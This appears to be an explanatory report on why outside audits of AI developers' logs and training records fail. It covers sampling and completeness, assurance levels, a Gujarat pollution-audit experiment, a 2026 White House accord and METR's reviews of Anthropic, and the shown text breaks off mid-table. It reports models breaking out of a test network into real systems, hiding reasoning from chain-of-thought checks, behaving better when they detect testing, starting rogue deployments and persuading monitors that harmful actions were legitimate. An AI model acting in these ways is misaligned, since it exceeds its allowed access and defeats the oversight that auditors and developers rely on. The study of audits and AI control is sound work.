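# How Third-Party Audits of AI Logs and Training Records Fail

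## What an outside audit of AI records examines

A third-party audit is an outside organisation's examination of a company's claims or systems for others who rely on the result. Investors have relied on such audits of company accounts since the nineteenth century, but the practice is new in artificial intelligence. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) proposed it as an alternative to letting developers assess their own claims. The paper also argued for audit trails, which are records of how a company built and used a system, and precise measurement of computing use, both of which an auditor would need.

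Governments have since taken up the idea. Illinois became the first US state to require annual independent audits of companies that develop the most capable ("frontier") models, according to the law firm Cooley's briefing *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, would hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026.

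Much of what these auditors want to know about happened out of their sight, in data centres and in pre-release tests. They therefore depend on files, and the auditee (the company or system under audit) made nearly all of them.

### What developers record, and who controls it

A log is a time-ordered record of events that a computer system writes as it runs. A training record is any record of how a company made a model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists more than thirty sources of information that a company might open to an auditor, from board minutes to casual conversations with staff. Seven kinds of record matter most here.

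| Record | Contents | Who or what writes it | Who usually stores it and can delete it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage logs | Users' requests and the model's replies, with times and accounts | The software that serves the model | The developer or its cloud host, often under a fixed deletion schedule |
| Agent transcripts | Everything in one AI run: inputs, written reasoning, tool calls, outputs | The program that runs the model | Whoever operates that program: the developer or a testing contractor |
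| Monitoring alerts | Runs or messages that looked suspicious | An automatic filter, often another AI model | The developer |
| Training data lists | Names, sources and versions of datasets | Engineers and their data-processing scripts | The developer |
| Code and settings | The programs and options behind a training run | Engineers, through software that keeps earlier versions | The developer, whose administrators can also rewrite the version history |
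| Saved weights | Snapshots of the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the model's behaviour | The training program, at intervals | The developer, which may discard old snapshots because they are large |
| Computing use | Which chips ran which job, and for how long | Scheduling software in the data centre | The developer; a cloud company that rents out the chips also keeps its own billing records |

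One company controls most of what is listed in the last column. Rented computing is the main case in which an outsider routinely holds a second record of the same activity, so it is the easiest place to start with reconciliation, the comparison of records that different parties keep.

Developers often decide how long to keep their records. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has written that it "generally" stores the traces of its benchmark tests, but this is not a commitment to keep them. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to maintain technical documentation and logs. But *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) lists weak logging and incomplete documentation among the main obstacles to auditing AI, and notes that developers in a fast-moving industry tend to see such paperwork as optional.

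### Who audits, and why testing the model is not enough

By convention, there are three types of audit. In a first-party audit, a company examines its own products, as many in-house AI ethics teams do. In a second-party audit, a customer examines a supplier, as when a city checks a face-recognition product for bias before buying it. In a third-party audit, the examiner is outside the customer-supplier relationship. ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), the current international standard, classifies certification audits and statutory audits as third-party audits.

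It isn't always clear whether an auditor is external. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes third-party auditors as "ostensibly" independent. Some people would call a consultant hired by the developer a third party, but the paper points out that this consultant may not count as external oversight, since the developer pays them.

An audit of records also differs from a direct test, in which the auditor gives the model questions or tasks and observes what it does. A test provides first-hand evidence, but only about one version of the model, on the day of the test and in the auditor's set-up. Only records or witnesses can establish facts about the past, such as whether the model reached the internet last April or which books were in its training data.

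Tests also depend on records. The same model weights can behave differently with different standing instructions, a looser filter or a new tool, so an auditor who tests a model in May needs some way to know that customers are using the same setup in June. Brundage and colleagues call the failure to notice such changes "configuration drift". They class it as an abstraction error, meaning that the auditor is right about the part examined but wrong about the whole.

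### One claim, from event to published report

A developer might claim that no model reached the internet during testing. The claim matters because developers test their models' hacking skills on practice targets, which should be in a sealed network. Information about what happened reaches the public in five stages: the event, the record, the selection of records for the auditor, the auditor's judgement and the published report.

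An audit first examines the event itself, which the company may be mistaken about. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes such a case. Claude models received break-in exercises and were told they had no internet access. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the contractor whose test environment it was, knew that a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The models broke into the real systems of three organisations. If an auditor had asked managers at either company beforehand to sign a statement that the network was sealed, they would have signed a false statement in good faith.

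The audit next examines the records. Either a network log, which lists the machines that a computer contacted, or the transcripts of the runs could have exposed the open connection. Both kinds of record can fail by being altered or by leaving things out. A record has integrity if it has not changed since it was made. Engineers can protect integrity with a tamper-evident log, for instance one that chains each entry mathematically to the entry before. Coverage is the share of relevant events that the records contain, or that the auditor's search reached. A network log from nine of ten test machines may have perfect integrity and still be useless if the tenth machine was the one online.

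Somebody then has to choose which records the auditor sees. A company can withhold bad transcripts deliberately or overlook them by mistake, and the audit misses them either way. A single connection would disprove a claim such as "no model reached the internet", so clean transcripts support that claim only to the extent that the set is complete. The auditor therefore has to confirm that nothing material is missing, which Brundage and colleagues call the completeness problem.

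One safeguard they suggest is random sampling of logs, so that the company doesn't choose what the auditor sees. Sampling works well for common faults but often misses rare ones. Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs found six that had led to break-ins. An auditor who drew 1,000 of those runs at random would have had about a 96 per cent chance of missing all six. To have a 95 per cent chance of drawing at least one, the auditor would have had to read about 55,000 transcripts, and would still have needed to recognise the problem on sight.

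The alternative is to search everything by machine, as Anthropic did. AI agents carried out the search and missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access, which Anthropic disclosed in a follow-up assessment that September. Coverage therefore depends on both what the company kept and what the search reached.

The fourth stage is judgement. An auditor can misread even a complete, unaltered transcript, because it contains both what the model did and what the model wrote about what it was doing. The model's written account includes its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before or between its actions. In July Anthropic took the models' written remarks about being in a simulation as a fair guide to what they believed. By September it had concluded that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". An auditor can check for internet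 access by ignoring the model's commentary and looking for real web addresses in the tool outputs, but there is no fairly simple way like this to determine why a model acted.

Pay, selection, access or career ties can also bias an auditor's judgement toward the auditee's interest. This is called auditor capture, and it can happen without bribery. Arthur Andersen, auditor to the energy company Enron before its collapse, had also done extensive consulting for Enron, so it was auditing work it had helped to design. When checking the internet claim, a captured auditor might accept the company's explanation of an odd network address without asking for the underlying log.

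The audit ends with a report, which can overstate what the auditors found. If "We found no sign of internet access in the transcripts we received" is shortened to "no model reached the internet", a claim about the transcripts searched becomes a claim about what the models did. Redaction, the removal of information from a report before publication, can mislead readers in a similar way if it takes out the sentence that explained how few transcripts there were. Brundage and colleagues accept that the public will often get a summary while the company's board gets the full text, but they want every report to state its scope and the conditions under which its conclusion holds.

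An audit's scope is easy to overlook. One of the three models in Anthropic's July disclosure was an internal research model that the company had no plans to release, so an audit limited to products on sale could have been entirely accurate without examining it.

### The AI Assurance Levels

Audits differ in how much of this chain the auditor checks and how much they take on the company's word. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to grade this difference. The paper came out with the launch of AVERI, a non-profit that Brundage, OpenAI's former policy chief, set up to promote such audits. The lowest level resembles the outside evaluations that AI companies already use, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026).

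| Level | Time and typical access | What the auditor takes on trust | Rough cost | Readiness, as of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to the model, a few internal documents | The company's statements, largely at face value | $300,000–$600,000 | Achievable |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; samples of training and testing logs, computing records, staff interviews | That the sampled areas are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, given investment |
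| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models and training data, continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year | Not yet feasible; possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs throughout, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | That nobody has a wholly new evasion technique or an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year | Not yet feasible; possibly late 2027 |

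The dates for the upper two levels assume that large investments begin soon, and Brundage and colleagues attach "very high uncertainty" to the costs.

At AAL-1, the auditor would probably have accepted the internet claim, that the test network was sealed, because everyone involved believed it. An AAL-2 auditor would ask for logs and might catch the misconfiguration by inspecting how the contractor had set up its machines. Reading a sample of transcripts would most likely have turned up nothing, given the arithmetic above. At AAL-3, an automatic monitor would watch all major systems as they ran, making this the first level with a good chance of detecting six runs in 141,006. AAL-4 adds protection against a company that tampers with the monitor itself, and is modeled on arms control, where each side assumes that the other will cheat if it can.

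Brundage and colleagues distinguish mainly between the two lower levels, which can find errors, and the two upper levels, which also aim to find fraud. This distinction is slightly too simple, because a lower-level audit can miss errors too. The open connection in Anthropic's tests was an error that involved no deception, and an AAL-2 audit could easily have missed it. A rare accident in a huge body of records is hard to find even if nobody is hiding it.

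The scale is also an untested proposal. Its lists of what each level can and cannot detect rest on expert judgement and on analogies with finance, aviation and arms control. Nobody has yet measured, for example, how often an AAL-2 audit catches a developer that reports only its favourable test results. Several contributors work for organisations that test or certify AI systems, and would gain from demand for audits. These problems don't make the levels wrong, and the proposal is unusually frank about what auditors take on trust at each level.

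For now, the paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Both levels assume that the company is not trying to deceive its auditor.

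## Who chooses and pays the auditor: an experiment in Gujarat and the White House accord

A company does not need to deceive an auditor who already has a reason to please it. In most audit markets, the client chooses the auditor, pays the fee and decides whether to rehire the auditor the next year, so a strict auditor can lose business to a lenient one. The effect on audit reports is hard to measure because outsiders seldom know what an honest report would have contained. The best measurement comes from research on factory pollution in India, where researchers could repeat an auditor's reading at the same chimney within days.

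Duflo, Greenstone and two colleagues ran a two-year randomised experiment with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, a heavily industrial Indian state, and reported it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They knew of no enacted reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors. They studied audits of wastewater and boiler smoke, but AI companies are now adopting the same arrangement, in which a company hires and pays its own auditor.

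### How factories bought their audits

The High Court of Gujarat created the state's audit scheme in 1996 because it thought government inspections were failing. Plants with high pollution potential had to submit an audit every year. The plants in this study hired and paid private firms to do the audits. The firms' teams visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the wastewater and the boiler chimney, and reported to both the plant and the regulator.

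The court had foreseen that auditors might favour their clients. Audit teams needed science or engineering degrees and had to renew their certification every two years. No team could audit more than 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The regulator could decertify an auditor for filing false reports.

These rules did not work, and the low price of audits was one sign of it. Plants outside the reform paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480 at the time) for an audit. The researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, cost about 40,000. Auditors and plants both said in interviews that a report could cost as little as 10,000. At those prices, some auditors were presumably not taking all the readings they reported. The regulator trusted the reports so little that it gave most of them only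 a cursory review.

### What the experiment changed

The researchers randomly assigned 233 of the 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat to a reformed audit system. The other 240 went on hiring auditors as before.

In the reformed system, the research team randomly assigned each plant an auditor it had to use. A central fund paid a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced return visits to re-measure a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the re-measurements got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

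Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at a sample of the ordinary plants, without warning the auditors. The researchers then had two readings of the same pollutants for plants under both systems, taken at the same spot and nearly the same time.

| Final audit season | Plants that hired their own auditor | Plants in the reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particulate readings just under the legal limit (75–100 per cent of it) | 73% | 39% |
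| Re-measured particulate readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| False compliance, all pollutants: reported compliance minus re-measured compliance | 28.8 percentage points | about 5 percentage points |

At the ordinary plants, about 56 per cent of re-measured readings met the legal standard, but auditors reported a figure almost 29 points higher. The reform removed about four-fifths of that gap.

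Part of the gap might not be the auditor's fault, because plants knew when the auditor was coming and could have run their filters harder that day, while the return visits were unannounced. But plants in both systems knew the audit dates, so this can't easily explain why the gap nearly closed in one of them. It also fits badly with the large number of readings just under the limit, since real pollution levels would be more spread out.

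The same firms reported differently under the two systems, so the reform did more than bring in more honest people. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked in both systems at once. When the researchers compared each firm's readings across the two, a reading was 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at a plant in the reformed system than at a plant that had hired the firm directly.

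Plants in the reformed group also polluted less than those in the ordinary group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations in an independent survey about six months after the last audit visits. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. Part of the difference came from a few extremely dirty plants in the ordinary group. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the estimate shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14. The reform barely changed the share of readings within the legal limit.

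The way the regulator penalised plants probably explains this pattern. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 per cent of its actions against plants that polluted at over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent of those against plants less than 50 per cent above it. The plants that reduced their pollution were the worst polluters, the only ones with much to fear from an accurate report.

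The experiment cannot show which of the four changes produced the results, so it does not prove that a central fund would work on its own. The researchers applied the changes as a package because 473 plants were too few to test each one separately. Two comparisons are suggestive, but neither was randomised. Reported pollution in the reformed group rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the accuracy pay began. At ordinary plants, auditors reported more accurately if the colleges had recently re-measured one of their other clients. The changes also probably depend on each other. A flat fee does little if the plant can still choose a friendly auditor, and without checks, auditors may simply keep higher pay or return it to the plant as a kickback.

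### From chimneys to AI records

The finding about firms that worked under both systems probably applies best to AI audits. It suggests that credentials are weak protection when the client controls the fee. Gujarat already had certification, a limit on repeat engagements and a penalty for false reports, but auditors still falsely reported more than a quarter of readings as compliant.

Repeating the measurement, much as the engineering colleges did, works for only some AI audits. If a developer keeps the exact version of a model, a second evaluator can rerun a test and compare the results. A second auditor checking what an AI agent did last spring, however, can only reread the same logs, which would expose a careless or biased first reading but not a gap in the logs.

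Paying auditors for accuracy is harder still. The Gujarat fund could score its auditors because they reported a number for each pollutant, which someone else could measure independently. Few claims about AI safety controls can be checked this way. Even in Gujarat the scoring was crude, because it averaged an auditor's errors across pollutants, so a reading that was too high could cancel out another that was too low.

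Better information changed behaviour in the experiment because the regulator had the power to act on it. In the year before the experiment began, about one in ten of the plants that later submitted audits had lost their water or electricity at least once on the regulator's orders.

### What the White House accord requires

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, which is part of SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described a two-page text with four layers of oversight. Each company should have:

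- controls that monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and that keep the models from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same thing
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

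The September text gave no dates. In December the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force, but set no deadline for an auditor to finish any work. Under the timetable Stan set out, each company is to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and to aim to hold a first board committee meeting to review compliance.

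Oddly, the deadline for hiring the auditor falls a month before the deadline for the minimum standards, which are the company's own. An auditor can check whether a control works as the company intended, but that doesn't show whether the standards are strict enough. A developer with modest standards could pass more easily than one with ambitious ones.

| | Gujarat, ordinary system | Gujarat, reformed system | White House accord |
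|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the auditor | The plant | The research team, at random | The developer |
| Who pays | The plant | A central fund, at a flat rate | The developer, since it does the hiring |
| Who checks the auditor | The regulator, on paper | Engineering colleges, unannounced | Nobody specified |
| Standard | Legal limits for each pollutant | The same limits | Minimum internal standards, due by 31 January 2027 |
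| Who gets the report | The plant and the regulator | The plant and the regulator | A committee of the developer's board |
| If the auditee falls short | Warnings, closure or loss of utilities | The same | No legal penalty |

On paper, then, the accord's audit terms are weaker than those of the ordinary Gujarat system, which failed. The accord's main addition is the board committee, whose members are supposed to be independent of management and would hear from the auditor directly. But they still owe their duties to the company, and a director may reasonably prefer fixing a problem quietly to having the finding published.

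A company that misses a deadline or ignores its auditor has only broken a promise. Mascellino reported that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI firms should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Congress has a starting point in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June that includes "Independent Verification" in the heading of one of its subtitles.

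### The auditors' own complaints

Desai (2026), who audits for a living, objected in *Schellman CEO* that the accord calls for independent assessments without defining who may conduct them, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. In her example, an evaluator agrees to a narrow scope, runs its tests and issues a favourable report, which customers may read as an endorsement of the whole system. The evaluator may also have helped to design the controls it examined.

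Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, openness about methods, disclosure of commercial ties and outside review of the assessors' work. She also recommends accreditation where appropriate. Her company, Schellman, sells accredited AI assessments, so such rules would favour it over rivals without accreditation. All of her proposals would leave the developer choosing and paying its assessor. They resemble the rules Gujarat had before the experiment, with the important exception of outside review. That review could work like the colleges' return visits if the reviewers repeated some of the tests.

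In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), another practitioner appealed more openly to auditors' financial interests, calling for rules because a credible market protects careful auditors "from being undercut by those who don't" do the work properly. The Gujarat prices suggest this self-interested argument is also right, since the cheapest way to supply a buyer who mainly wants a favourable report is to skip the measurements.

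Making an audit compulsory does not help much if the auditee decides whether it needs one. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, bars employers from using automated hiring software unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has posted a summary of the results. The law covers only software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and in practice each employer decides whether its own software does. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 posted audits and 13 of the notices that the law requires for job applicants. The missing audits do not prove that anyone broke the law, because an outsider cannot tell an employer that ignored the rules from one that decided they did not apply, hence the paper's title. The city's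 own enforcement agency reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. When the New York State Comptroller's staff re-examined the same companies for *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), they found at least 17 potential cases.

The accord leaves AI developers similar discretion, since they choose an auditor, agree on a scope with it and write the standards. Even a sound audit can mislead the public if the client controls what is released. Raji and colleagues pointed to the hiring-software company HireVue, which commissioned an audit from the consultancy ORCAA. HireVue acted as an intermediary between the auditor and the public, and accounts of the findings conflicted.

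### Other ways to appoint and pay

The most direct remedy is for every developer above a certain size to pay into a common fund, which would pay auditors at a rate set in advance. The Gujarat experiment supports this only partly, because the researchers raised the money for their fund themselves and never tested whether plants would accept a levy. Cost is unlikely to be the obstacle for the largest AI companies. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a moderate-assurance audit costs $1 million or more, which is a small sum for any of the six signatories. A flat fee tempts auditors to do less work and keep the difference, so someone would still have to check them.

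A payment pool is not much use if the developer still chooses which auditor it pays, so a regulator or other outside body would have to assign the auditor. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where an auditor must spend a lot to learn a client's affairs. Learning a frontier developer's training systems would surely require such spending. But longer assignments also give the auditor's staff more time to make friends at the company or start hoping for a job there.

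Cooling-off periods address that last problem by making people wait before they move between auditor and auditee. The US Congress included one in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after the Enron scandal. An accounting firm may not audit a public company if one of the company's top executives worked on its audit for the firm within the previous year. Congress did not require companies to change audit firms at intervals, although three former heads of the US securities regulator had testified in favour of it. The Gujarat experiment didn't test cooling-off periods. The state already had a related rule, a three-year limit on repeat work, but it clearly wasn't enough while plants could still choose the replacement.

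All of this depends on having enough auditors. The Gujarat study involved 42 audit firms in its first year and 34 in its second, and once the fee covered the work, more firms volunteered than the researchers could use. The pool for frontier AI is much smaller. Desai noted that technical evaluators understand how models behave and assurance professionals understand controls and evidence, but neither background alone qualifies someone to assess every part of an AI system. A strict cooling-off rule would shrink the pool further, since many of the people who can interpret a training run learned to do so at one of the developers. Better pay should attract more entrants over time, but it is unlikely to do so by 31 December. In the meantime, barring developers from dismissing their auditors before the end of a fixed term would secure part of the benefit of assignment without requiring a large pool.

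Developers can also argue that an auditor they did not choose would learn less. Besides reading files, an auditor needs engineers to explain what each dataset name refers to and why a run stopped halfway, and people tend to be more forthcoming with someone they invited. Raji and colleagues compared audit systems in fields from finance to nursing homes and found that all of them had some way to give auditors access to confidential material, whereas outsiders examining AI have struggled to get it. A law could give AI auditors that access, but it could not make a developer's staff more willing to help.

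Gujarat gives some evidence on both points. Plants that failed to submit an audit risked closure and the loss of water and electricity, yet about 30 per cent submitted nothing in a given year, some because they disputed that the rules applied to them. Plants with assigned auditors submitted reports about as often as the others, so taking away the choice of auditor did not noticeably drive them out of the system.

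Auditors also need oversight. For the accounts of American public companies, Sarbanes-Oxley gave that job to a private non-profit body that decides which firms may audit, investigates them and sets fines. AI has no equivalent yet, but *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that leaders at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were in talks about a standards body of their own that would test advanced models before release. The idea came from an essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that polices American stockbrokers. Such a body could collect fees, assign auditors and repeat some of their tests, which would cover most of what the Gujarat reform did. But if three of the companies it supervised also wrote its rules and controlled its budget, it would have the same kind of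 conflict of interest as an auditor chosen and paid by the company it audits.

A government could avoid that by doing the testing itself. Microsoft, which did not sign the accord, proposes in *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026) that the most advanced models undergo mandatory government tests before release, alongside assessment by qualified third parties. Taxpayers would then fund at least one examiner whom no developer could replace. But governments have been short of staff for this kind of work. Raji and colleagues noted that a 2022 federal bill on algorithms would have added 75 posts at the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, because the agency lacked the capacity to audit.

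The main argument for leaving the market alone is that an auditor that approves a dangerous system risks losing the reputation that makes its reports worth buying. Even in Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors known for accuracy could charge more, and they accept that each auditor has more to lose in a market with only a few. AI developers are also under far more public scrutiny than a dye factory in Surat. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI have all disclosed incidents in which their models reached beyond a test environment, so they do not hide every bad result.

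But only mistakes that come to light can hurt an auditor's reputation, and an auditor can also become known for leniency among the clients who hire it. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake. An audit team in Gujarat could have up to 15 clients a year and survive the loss of one. The accord has six signatories, so an AI auditor that offended one of them could lose a sixth of that market.

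## What the auditor may see and publish: METR's reviews of Anthropic

An auditor can depend on a company even if the company doesn't pay it. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, tests frontier models and has reviewed Anthropic's assessments of its own risks since 2025. Donations fund METR, and it takes no payment for its evaluations, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). AI companies do give it access and free tokens (the units of text by which they normally charge for use of a model), which it also uses for its own research and engineering. The access probably matters more than the tokens, because without it METR could say little about what goes on inside a developer.

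That access comes with confidentiality restrictions. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels, from public to internally siloed. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. Most of METR's staff may therefore be unable to check those researchers' conclusions.

Each agreement between METR and Anthropic has had to settle what METR may see, whether Anthropic can block publication of a review, and what Anthropic may delete from it. METR's position on access and publication improved a good deal between October 2025 and November 2026, but deletion remained a problem.

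### The pilot and the spring reviews

Anthropic's first "sabotage risk report" covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic concluded that there was a very low but not negligible risk that these models would act on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. It sent METR a draft in August 2025, and METR published its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) in October.

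The reviewers read the draft with and without redactions, an internal team's critique of it, and sample data from earlier tests. Under a non-disclosure agreement, Anthropic checked METR's text before publication and made no changes. METR's informal understanding was that the check was meant to prevent leaks and gave Anthropic no say over METR's conclusions.

The most useful part of the pilot was a checklist of assumptions that METR asked Anthropic to confirm. One was that training had not penalised the model for writing about deception or cheating in its chain of thought. A model trained that way might learn to leave such thoughts out and still act on them, which would make its transcripts poor evidence of its intentions. Anthropic first indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure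 might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The first answer was presumably an honest mistake, but an auditor who only collected signed statements would have relied on it.

METR's other checks were less complete. It wanted to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's answers and compare their accounts with those answers, but it had done only one interview before publishing. That employee's account mostly matched Anthropic's answers. METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods) had gone into the newer model. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low.

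Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions in the risk report. The redacted text covered details of training methods, data filtering, differences between model generations and internal research. METR read this text, found the redactions justified on balance, and confirmed that Anthropic had marked each one in place so readers could see where text was missing.

The next review, in March 2026, covered a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) received a version that included five passages Anthropic had removed from the public one. METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it found several of the supporting claims weak. It said the model might have behaved better in Anthropic's alignment tests because it could tell it was being tested, and that the tests had missed some mild misbehaviour. METR added that it was more confident because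 the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

By May, the gap between conclusion and evidence had widened. Anthropic had argued in its February 2026 risk report, partly from a survey of how its staff used Opus 4.6, that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from that model, or a weaker one, automating research and development in any field. METR objected to the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but agreed because its own tests and the absence of public reports of such automation supported it. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* also drew on non-public material, but this time METR did not judge whether Anthropic was right to leave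 it out.

In both spring reviews, METR based its agreement partly on facts from outside Anthropic, such as weeks of uneventful public use. A reader can check those facts without special access.

### The four-company report

Also in May 2026, METR published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together. The report examined whether the AI agents that these companies use internally could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents plausibly could start small ones but could not make them highly robust against security measures. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the raw chain of thought, and information about how the company monitored its agents.

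The companies had no right to approve the report, which was an improvement on earlier arrangements. But they could redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. Until a company had approved the use of its information, it could also leave the exercise without any announcement. The report covers the four companies that chose to stay, and readers can't tell whether a fifth dropped out.

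METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies had affected the work. It had offered the silent exit partly for that reason and had set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Each omission may have been reasonable, but if METR did not hold flattering claims to the same standard, the report as a whole would be biased towards the companies. METR stood by its conclusions and wrote that future assessments need clearer disclosure standards.

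### October 2026: a veto that Anthropic did not use

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as of 15 July as low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument for that rating for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They described their review as relatively lightweight and based it solely on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Such a review is close to the lowest of the AI Assurance Levels.

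Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, but did neither. METR made minor changes, mostly to wording, after feedback from Anthropic, but did not change any conclusion.

An unused veto can still affect what the public reads, since reviewers know about it as they write. METR's assurance covers changes made during Anthropic's check, but if the reviewers held back in the first draft, there would be no trace of it. There is little sign that they did so here. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, described the findings as harsh. METR agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and it gave little credit to safeguards or alignment training. It was also not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a high risk.

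Anthropic used a benchmark of "covert capabilities" as a guide to whether its models could evade monitoring inside the company. METR objected that it was a poor guide because it missed tactics such as persuading the monitor that a harmful action was legitimate. Models had since used such tactics in real incidents. At least one incident also fitted a category of misalignment that Anthropic had argued was unlikely, which weakened the case for expecting few others.

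Anthropic left METR's review intact but had already redacted the public version of its own report. According to 春夏冬, the internal version included past examples of worrying behaviour and described how the monitoring had responded. After reading this material, METR judged two ways a model might sabotage safety research to be riskier, and the monitoring to be weaker, than the public information suggested. It recommended that Anthropic publish four of the redacted items.

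Readers can check the objection to the benchmark against the public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which sets out the case claim by claim and has an appendix on monitoring. The withheld examples made METR more worried, but readers can't judge whether that worry was justified. Reviewers who had seen only the public version would probably have criticized Anthropic less, because they wouldn't have seen those examples.

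METR could see what Anthropic had cut from the public version, but it had a similar problem with the internal version, because it could not see what Anthropic had left out of it.

### November 2026: wide access, redacted evidence

METR's next assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), went well beyond a company report. It examined whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before, and how much of any speed-up came from AI doing part of the research. The answer matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026) explained in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic reaches this threshold when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause.

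METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's list of the data they saw, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), included training metrics, computing use, scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. Brinsa noted in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's own measurements of them.

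Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up.

The main public evidence is an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. METR's estimates from it vary a good deal with the method:

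| Analysis of the benchmark index | Speed-up since October 2025 |
|---|---|
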